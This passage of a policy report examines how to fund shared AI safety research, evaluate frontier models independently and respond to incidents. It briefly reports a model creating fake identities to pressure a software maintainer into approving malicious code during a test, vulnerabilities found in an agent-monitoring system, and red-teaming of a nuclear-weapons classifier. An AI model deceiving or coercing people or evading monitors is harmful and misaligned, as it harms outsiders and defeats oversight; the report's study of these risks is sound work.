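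Public money is easiest to justify when the research mainly protects people outside the participating companies. If the tools were worth only $4 million to each company, or $24 million in total, they would still be worth building if they saved everyone else more than $36 million. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance among ways to improve AI security. One purpose of such partnerships would be to pay for protections that no company can justify commercially. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that could profit from its recommendations.

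Companies also pay for outside research on their own when it suits their business. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per grant for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The credits are for the company's own service, Tinker, so they probably cost it less than face value and bring in users.

The largest public example of pooled funding is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI later gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the eventual £27 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about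 £450,000.

The Project avoided the waiting problem by asking companies for sums small enough to give without expecting much in return. This also limits the Project's size. Its £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, or three fifths of what the tools in the example would cost.

### Who owns, reviews and publishes the results

The Alignment Project's researchers own what they produce. The Project receives a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This arrangement would also work well for a joint institution, because every member could use a defense regardless of which member developed it.

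Each shortlisted applicant worked for about four weeks with an expert from the AI Security Institute to improve the proposal. That expert could not sit on the final assessment panel. But under the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence selection and only funded additional projects that had already passed review. Other funders could act differently, and a company would naturally prefer research that made its own approach look sound. A joint institution should collect the money first and let one independent panel decide how to spend it.

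The Project's terms are weakest on publication. Restrictions depend on the project and its funder, and the Project told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results. For-profit applicants might receive venture capital in exchange for shares, which could bring further limits. A researcher could therefore apply without knowing whether the work would ever be public. It would be better to publish everything by default after a review of 60 days or less, in which members could remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Reviewers should have to explain each removal in writing.

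American government contracts may not protect a developer's data. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, a model contract for the department's main AI program, leaves the parties to divide intellectual property in a later agreement. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, which governs a national physics laboratory, gives the government unlimited rights in all the data it receives. The government may also remove confidentiality markings, but it must give the supplier at least 30 days to correct them. Developers are unlikely to hand over training records on those terms. An agreement for safety research should give the government the findings, while the model and its records stay with the company.

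### Where staff and computing power come from

Outsiders can test a finished model with modest computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites an estimate that a cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas xAI's Colossus cluster has 200,000. The cost comes from security, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which hostile states would try to steal. The Federation estimates that a larger federal center with secure computing and 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Less sensitive work could use the Energy Department's computers.

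Renting space on an existing classified cloud may be a quicker option for the most sensitive experiments. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, opened a cloud service for classified nuclear information, which it built with Amazon (NNSA, 2026). If an institution could rent space there, it would avoid years of construction, but its staff would need clearances.

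None of this would let outsiders study how dangerous behavior develops during the training of a frontier model, because they can't afford to train one. Those experiments have to happen inside the companies. An institution can suggest experiments, pay for independent researchers to visit, and arrange for several companies to run the same experiment so that the results are comparable.

Good researchers are harder to find than chips. The UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but has had trouble keeping the ones who worked on alignment. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project have left to found a nonprofit, Resolution. They decided against joining a company partly because "we might need to yell" if the research shows that alignment is very difficult. They also think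 company safety teams have converged on too few ideas.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from a single philanthropic funder that is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. If the other $108 million supported 60 people for three years, it would provide $600,000 per person a year, including computing, which is over three times what the proposed National AI Laboratory could spend per person. Government will struggle to keep its best alignment researchers against that level of funding.

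The UK's AI Security Institute promised a second round of grants for the summer of 2026, but its page for *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar program that year as unlikely. A researcher who turned down other work to prepare an application would be reluctant to trust the next promise. A joint institution should have money for at least three rounds before it announces the first.

Borrowing staff from companies is less risky for research than for evaluation, because an engineer's bias toward the home company can't do much to affect a theorem or an experiment that others repeat. But Resolution expects to compete with existing organizations for a small number of experienced researchers, and any new institution would too. A government might therefore add the most by training younger people, which Resolution does not plan to do for now.

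### National laboratories and AI companies

A filter for questions about nuclear weapons is the best evidence that a company and a government can build a defense together. From April 2024, NNSA staff spent about a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's model, Claude. They then listed warning signs that separate weapons questions from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. Anthropic turned it into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

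The two sides could not test the classifier on their most realistic data because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts for the tests. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic made improvements and tried again. Anthropic reported that in a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

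By those figures, nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, whereas almost all real conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still have had a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. So it is not surprising that the classifier flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on part of its real traffic. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

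Anthropic planned to give the method to the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. The research in the third row of the table of shareable research should be shared the same way.

The partnership depended on good relations that soon broke down. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may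 have a Claude problem now* (2026). A dispute over military contracts could therefore have ended unrelated work on nuclear safety. Safety research should have its own contract that sets out what happens to the warning signs and test prompts if either side leaves.

The Energy Department has since worked with AI companies on a much larger scale through its Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science. In December 2025 it signed memorandums with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), the department gives the aims as scientific discovery, national security and energy innovation. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that the two labs are leading 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals,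 and puts the whole program at $5 billion.

Companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the program's consortium by October 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic was among them, so its relations with the government had at least partly recovered. One percent of that total would be $24 million in credits, about two thirds of the Alignment Project's fund. The department could ask for that much for safety research without creating a new body.

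### What companies do without an institution

Companies already do some joint safety work without a charter, dues or a board. In 2025, for example, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published their findings.

Neither company had to hand over an unreleased model, so an institution would have had little to protect. Creating one to arrange more such exchanges would mostly add meetings. Companies and governments also make two-way arrangements, such as the AI Security Institute's research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The nuclear classifier came from an arrangement of this kind.

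Two-way agreements become cumbersome as more companies join. Six companies would need 15 agreements to share research with one another, but only six if each signed with an institution. NNSA could also give its warning signs to that institution instead of negotiating with every developer. The institution could include companies whose researchers have no friends at the others. Companies without such ties may need the most help.

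An institution would add most by doing necessary work that no company wants to do, such as maintaining shared tools, repeating other people's experiments and recording defenses that failed. Companies have little reason to publish failures, so their rivals probably waste months on the same ones. An institution could also publish results that embarrass a member, whereas company researchers usually need their employers' permission to publish a joint paper. If it has done none of this after two years, the companies should close it and go back to working together directly.

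### How each legal form would host the research

The national laboratories that worked on the nuclear classifier are federally funded research centers. This form suits work that needs classified information or secure computers. Its weakness is that the sponsor can stop funding the research after a political quarrel or because it prefers faster AI progress. Companies may also refuse to contribute anything valuable if the contract gives the government unlimited rights in it.

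In a consortium, the companies could sign the all-or-nothing contract, lend engineers and build tools together. A consortium would be the quickest option to set up, because the Frontier Model Forum exists and its AI Safety Fund already makes grants. But members might agree only on research that threatens none of them. The Fund could end up paying for repeated studies of how to evaluate chatbots while nobody compares the companies' failed defenses.

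A chartered corporation could run a permanent program like the Alignment Project. It could accept money from Congress, companies and philanthropists, and an independent board could choose the projects. Congress could still cut its funding, and a grant-maker with no models of its own would have to rely on the companies for access to theirs. It might gradually fill its portfolio with theoretical research because outsiders can do that without the companies' permission.

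A supervised self-regulatory body would solve the payment problem most completely, since every member would have to contribute. But because the body would also inspect and punish its members, an engineer who told its research staff about a failed safeguard might worry that an examiner would find out. Companies would therefore share only their successes. The body would need to separate its research staff from its examiners and adopt a written rule that examiners can't use what companies disclose for research. Even then, it might favor funding studies that supported its existing rules.

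## Setting up independent evaluation of frontier models

Setting up an evaluation of a frontier model requires deciding who grants access, who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who sets the standard, who sees the report and who can delay the release. In the United States, developers still make most of these decisions. The government's evaluator, CAISI, has testing agreements with five companies, but it is small, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its results.

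### What happened to CAISSI

The agency now called CAISSI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under an executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

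The companies kept cooperating through these changes. Anthropic and OpenAI first signed testing agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and the center renegotiated the older agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the President's AI action plan. The agreements let the center test models before and after release.

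The center's leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 its new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, held the post for four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent agency, NIST, is now also its acting director.

The fullest account of the center's condition is an Associated Press story from November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and Congress had been asking why since August. The center had reported publicly on American companies in late 2024, when the US and UK institutes jointly published their tests of new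 models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Critics told the AP that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others argued that closer ties to the President could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument about prominence is reasonable, since a company will probably answer an evaluator faster if the President's staff listen to that evaluator, but the one about money is weaker because Congress controls the budget. The informality of the reporting line is a bigger problem than the White House's involvement. If the reporting line were in writing, Congress would at least know who could change a finding.

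Like CAISSI, Britain's AI Security Institute sits inside a government department, depends on companies' consent for access and dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, yet it still publishes research on what models can do. Being part of the government therefore doesn't explain CAISSI's silence. Britain may find it easier to be open because the largest frontier developers are American.

### Who grants access

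Developers can show an evaluator very different amounts.

| What the developer provides | What an evaluator can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model with its safeguards | What ordinary users will be able to do | Most public benchmarks |
| An unreleased model without safety filters | What the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards | SecureBio's biological tests |
| The best internal models and the raw text of their reasoning | How the company's own AI agents might misbehave | METR's pilot with four developers |
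| Internal data and interviews with staff | Whether the company's own risk reports are accurate | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined agents that the companies were using internally, which a test timed for a public release would miss.

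Each company decides how much outside evaluators may examine and can later withdraw that access. During METR's later assessment of Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). An access agreement should therefore list the subjects in advance and let the evaluator disclose which ones the company later withdraws.

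In June 2026 the President offered developers another way to give the government access. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It works in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, leads a classified benchmarking process. Its director decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models".
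2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and officials then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order says that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public's margin of safety depends on how long the partners have the model before its public release. Because the government helps choose the partners, officials could also reward friendly companies with early access to a powerful model. Publishing the selection criteria would reduce that risk without revealing anything about the models.

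The law firm alert *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) notes that the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutions. The think tank IAPS welcomed it for the same reason. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to the order's cybersecurity measures on their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short.

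The order also divides the work awkwardly. It puts the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in the lead, has the Commerce Department only consulted through NIST, and never mentions CAISSI. The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or deception. The participants in the September 2026 accord also differ from CAISSI's. Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed it, but Axios did not list them among the companies with testing agreements. A joint institution could offer developers one agreement that covers every kind of test.

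The drawback is that one institution would then hold everyone's secrets, and attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses.

Evaluators can also cause harm. Bot Mutiny reports that in a test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. An access agreement should settle who pays if a model harms an outsider during a test, because the evaluator designed the test and the developer built the model.

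### Who chooses the evaluator

Under the accord, each of the six signatories is to hire its own external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This arrangement is fast, and a company is more likely to open its files to an auditor it picked. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

A company can limit this problem by publishing its criteria. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was then working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. Accenture is the hardest to reconcile with the criteria, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude. Individuals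 can have conflicts too. One METR team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review that person's work.

The alternative is for someone else to assign the auditor. The best evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to hire and pay the firms that measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report an illegal reading as legal, and their plants cut their pollution.

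The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements. Measuring smoke from a chimney again is also much easier than repeating a test of a model that the company has since changed. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, but only a few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. An assignment system would therefore soon send the same evaluator to rival companies, and its staff would need strict rules about what information they could take from one to the next.

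Assigning evaluators is still worth adopting, with some adjustments. The institution could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer for two years and let the developer reject one name on stated grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The political obstacles are probably greater than the practical ones. In 2010, after the financial crisis, the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit-rating agencies to new securities instead of letting issuers choose them. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose their raters.

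### Who pays

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the AP. At Thomas's figure of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer, that would pay for ten engineers, or two for each company with a testing agreement, and leave nothing for computers, offices or security. The British budget would pay for about 80 engineers.

The federal pay cap keeps CAISI from paying such salaries, so it can afford more than ten people but will struggle to hire the ones the companies want. For comparison, the Software Engineering Institute, the Defense Department center in the plan for a National AI Laboratory, costs about $186,000 per person in all. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks, which would cost about $530,000 at $1 million per person per year.

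| What the money could buy in a year | CAISSI, $10 million | UK institute, about $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at $1 million each | 10 | 80 |
| Staff at the Software Engineering Institute's average cost | 54 | 430 |
| Assessments the size of METR's, at $1 million per person-year | 19 | 151 |

One such assessment every three months at each of CAISSI's five companies would mean twenty a year, at a total cost of $10.6 million. CAISSI would spend more than its whole budget on a single question per company each quarter, before it had tested any model for its ability to help with weapons. Congress could fix this with a sum that is small by federal standards. The June order doesn't fix it, because it relies on money that agencies already have. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

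METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyze data. This protects METR's independence from the company, but it leaves donors to decide how much evaluation happens. Direct payment from a company brings in more money but makes the evaluator less independent.

Pooled fees avoid most of this trade-off. The companies pay into one fund, which pays whichever evaluator the institution assigns. If the six signatories of the accord each had a METR-sized assessment every quarter, the 24 assessments would cost about $12.7 million a year, or $2.1 million per company. Even with computing and security added, the total would be trivial for companies of this size. Like a chartered corporation's fees, the payments should be compulsory, or at least fixed for several years in advance.

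### Who sets the standard

An evaluator needs to know which results count as a pass. For hacking, the NSA's director decides this through classified tests. Classification keeps the questions out of models' training data, where they would make the scores meaningless. But it also prevents outside researchers from judging the quality of the tests, and a developer might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can choose whom to tell.

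The government also keeps the rules of its voluntary framework secret, although they would help an attacker much less than the test questions would. The administration met the order's August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin (2026), *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September it made an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records under FOIA. The White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

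Secret rules favor the companies that have read them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview of the framework, and that a coalition from the left and right wants it published. The government could publish the procedure, including the deadlines, test categories, appeal process and criteria for trusted partners, and classify only the questions and the scores that would reveal a weakness.

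For most other dangers, the companies set the standard. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and the accord's four commitments had no dates until December 3. The White House then published these:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
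| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The auditors are oddly due a month before the standards they would check, so in January they will have to work from a plan or from standards of their own. The directors may have to review compliance with standards that are only days old. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. The dates are still better than none, because anyone can check in January whether each company has named its auditor.

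In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for audits. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. When a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether its training simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence itself more public, because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on an expert's private judgment.

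This is a strong objection to certificates, but it applies less to evaluations that report findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found, among other problems, that a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk. METR could identify these problems without an agreed standard of safety. For the next few years, evaluators should probably check companies' reasoning in this way and avoid the words "pass" and "certified".

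The research needed to produce real standards also needs funding. As Nguyen and colleagues propose, AI companies should not provide it, because a company that funds the study of dangerous capabilities can steer it toward dangers that its models don't have. The cost is modest because methods can be developed on older or open models. A government or philanthropic grant of five years or more would be enough, and it should bar the funder from reviewing results before publication.

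### Who sees the report

Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for an assessment but controlled what METR could publish. METR staff worked with the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on computing, staffing and benchmarks to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

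Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

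The evidence that remains public is mostly an index of benchmark scores. By that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations for the gap without choosing between them. The redacted material might settle the matter, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suspects that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, but outside readers can't check either possibility.

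The public still learned things from the assessment that Anthropic had not disclosed. In its August risk report, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic added that exceeding two seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

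METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. So far this hasn't happened at Anthropic, which gave METR its deepest access three months after the critical review in May. But METR has no right to that access, and a less tolerant company could choose another evaluator.

The choice of readers has more than two options:

| Who gets the full report | Advantage | Weakness |
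|---|---|---|
| The company only | It will show the evaluator the most | Nobody else can act on the findings |
| The company's independent directors | They can overrule managers | They owe their loyalty to shareholders |
| A federal agency | It can warn others and may have legal powers | Officials may bury the report or leak it |
| Congressional committees | They can question both company and agency | Members differ in expertise and discretion |
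| The public | Anyone can check the reasoning | Rivals and attackers can read it too |

The usual compromise is to give insiders a full report and the public a summary. This would work better if the leaders of the relevant congressional committees also received the full report. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give Congress the evidence without a new law. A company would be more willing to send CAISSI a full report if it knew who in the White House could read it, which is another reason to put the reporting line in writing.

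Redactions also need independent review. At present the company alone decides which information could help its rivals. A retired judge or a panel of engineers with no stake in any developer could hear the evaluator's objections within a week. Each redaction could expire after a year unless the company justified it again, because research secrets in this field lose value quickly. Under that rule, most of METR's redacted evidence would become public in November 2027.

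### Who can delay release

No outside evaluator can block the release of a frontier model. The June order rules out mandatory preclearance, and CAISSI's agreements give it access to a model but no veto. The government can still act when it is alarmed enough, as when it made Anthropic disable Fable 5 in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme. A developer that expects a surprise shutdown may be slower to show officials what its new model can do.

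Developers have a strong financial incentive not to delay a release. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a 30-day delay would postpone about $820 million in revenue, 82 times CAISSI's annual budget. Managers will challenge any finding that costs so much, and they will sometimes be right, because most alarms may be false.

Suppose developers submit twenty models a year to an independent evaluator, and one of them has a serious flaw. The evaluator's tests catch such a flaw 80% of the time and wrongly raise an alarm about 10% of sound models. Over a year, the evaluator would on average raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about 30% of alarms would be real. A 30% chance of a serious flaw is too low to justify banning a model, but high enough that the model should not be released the next day.

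A short automatic delay fits these numbers best. Each developer could agree in advance that a written objection from the evaluator postpones release by 14 days while both sides repeat the test. After that, only an agency with legal authority could extend the delay, and it would have to give reasons. The agreement should delay only the model that failed, because stopping rivals' releases too would start to look like the joint pause that worries antitrust lawyers.

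Fourteen days is long enough to repeat many tests of dangerous knowledge but too short to retrain a model, so the developer would usually have to add a safeguard or narrow the release. A false alarm would cost the company in this example about $380 million in postponed revenue. The company therefore has a strong reason to submit the model early, so that any objection arrives before the planned launch date.

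Independent evaluators should also check whether the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities they found, and their contracts should include funding for this follow-up. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

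### What the remedies would fix

Four proposals for improving audits tackle different parts of this process, so an institution could adopt all of them.

| Remedy | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, paid from pooled fees | Auditors' fear of losing a client | The company's control over access and redactions |
| Neutral money for standards | Companies' influence over what counts as safe | Disputes about how a standard applies to a new model |
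| Graded levels of audit assurance | Readers' uncertainty about how much an audit proves | A company's temptation to choose the cheapest level |
| FFRDCs as assessors | The shortage of people who may see both classified and company secrets | The sponsor's power to order fewer tests |

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

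Levels would help because the word "audited" now covers everything from a few days with a chatbot to eleven weeks of internal data. They would also show how far current audits are from the highest level. METR's work at Anthropic was unusually deep, but it would fall well short of that level because the company could still end a line of inquiry. Customers and officials might treat a low level as approval, so every certificate should state what the auditor did not see.

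FFRDCs are the best assessors of models' weapons-related capabilities. The national laboratories have cleared experts, secure rooms and experience testing Claude for nuclear knowledge. They would be less useful for judging whether a company's account of its own research is accurate, which takes people who know how frontier developers work. CAISI could direct the laboratories' testing if it kept a few people who can judge the tests.

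If only one remedy is possible at first, it should be to assign auditors to companies and pay them from pooled fees. The six signatories of the accord could adopt this by contract when they renew their auditors, at a cost of a few million dollars each. Neutral standards would take years to have an effect, and assurance levels mean little while companies can choose the auditors who award them.

### How each legal form would host evaluation

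The four forms differ mainly in who makes each decision.

| Decision | FFRDC | Consortium | Chartered corporation | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants access | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a statute requires it | The statute, as a condition of doing business |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The sponsoring agency | The members | The corporation's board | The SRO |
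| Who pays | Taxpayers | The members | Congress, donors or compulsory fees | The industry |
| Who sees the full report | The sponsor | The tested company, and others if it agrees | The board and anyone named in the charter | The SRO and its supervisor |
| Who can delay release | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless a statute says otherwise | The supervisor, or the SRO under approved rules |

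A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) would do the best classified testing but would probably have the most trouble reporting the results. If it depended on the Commerce Department, it would be indirectly exposed to the same pressures CAISI has recently faced. The first sign would be a growing gap between the number of models the center tests and the number of reports it publishes. Besides giving the center a right to publish, the founders could add a second sponsor so that no single department could end the work.

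Companies would probably share their models more readily in a consortium than anywhere else, and the members could start a pooled fund for evaluators within months. But the companies being tested would control the staff, and a member that failed a test could keep asking for more rounds of comments until the model was already on sale. The consortium should therefore leave the findings to outside evaluators and limit itself to paying them, maintaining secure rooms and keeping the list of assignments.

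A chartered corporation could have a fixed publication rule and a board that neither companies nor the White House fully controls, and Congress could name the committees entitled to its full reports. The corporation would also need a right of access to models, and persuading Congress to include one would be the hardest part of passing the charter. Without that right, the corporation could end up testing only public models, and always reporting on them after customers had started using them.

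A supervised SRO is the only one of the four that could normally compel access and enforce a delay, so in principle it suits this task best. But it would depend on its supervisor, whose leaders a president can now dismiss. If the supervisor published as little as CAISSI, the SRO could keep collecting reports that nobody outside read, while developers truthfully advertised that a federal regulator had examined every model. The SRO's charter should require a public summary of each examination within 90 days, whether or not the supervisor has commented.

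## Setting up incident response

Incident response begins when evaluation has missed a problem or nobody tested for it. It consists of five jobs: receiving reports, warning others who may be at risk, containing the harm, investigating the causes and publishing the lessons. A company that fears punishment will say less to a body that can punish it, so giving all five jobs to one body may work poorly even though it looks efficient.

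### Why one body should not do all five jobs

Aviation separates incident reporting and investigation from punishment. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report their own near misses. Few people want to confess to the agency that can take away their license, so NASA began receiving the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days. A third agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can subpoena records but cannot punish anyone, and the law bars plaintiffs from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

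AI incidents need a similar division of labor.

| Job | Time available | What it requires | Who should not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Hours | The trust of the people reporting | Anyone who can punish them |
| Warning others | Hours to days | Contacts at every organization at risk | A body that serves only its members |
| Containing the harm | Hours to days | Control of the systems, or legal power over whoever controls them | A body that can only advise |
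| Investigating causes | Months | A right to records, models and interviews | The company, or anyone who tested the model beforehand |
| Publishing lessons | Days for basic facts, months for the rest | Freedom to embarrass companies and officials | Anyone who needs the company's permission |

An evaluator should not investigate incidents, because an investigation may show that its own tests missed the danger. The enlarged Commerce Department center that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would have this conflict of interest, since it would both evaluate models and send emergency warnings to the President and the National Security Council. The Federation also suggests that the White House consider an incident-reporting system with subpoena power, like the transportation board's. That system should be outside the center. Mitch and colleagues describe an option for AI security that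 would combine incident reports, inspections and penalties in a single regime under a new Commerce Department institute. This would be simple to run, but companies would have their lawyers write the reports because the reports could lead to penalties.

### Four precedents from cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has had separate institutions for most of these jobs for decades, and each has shown a different weakness.

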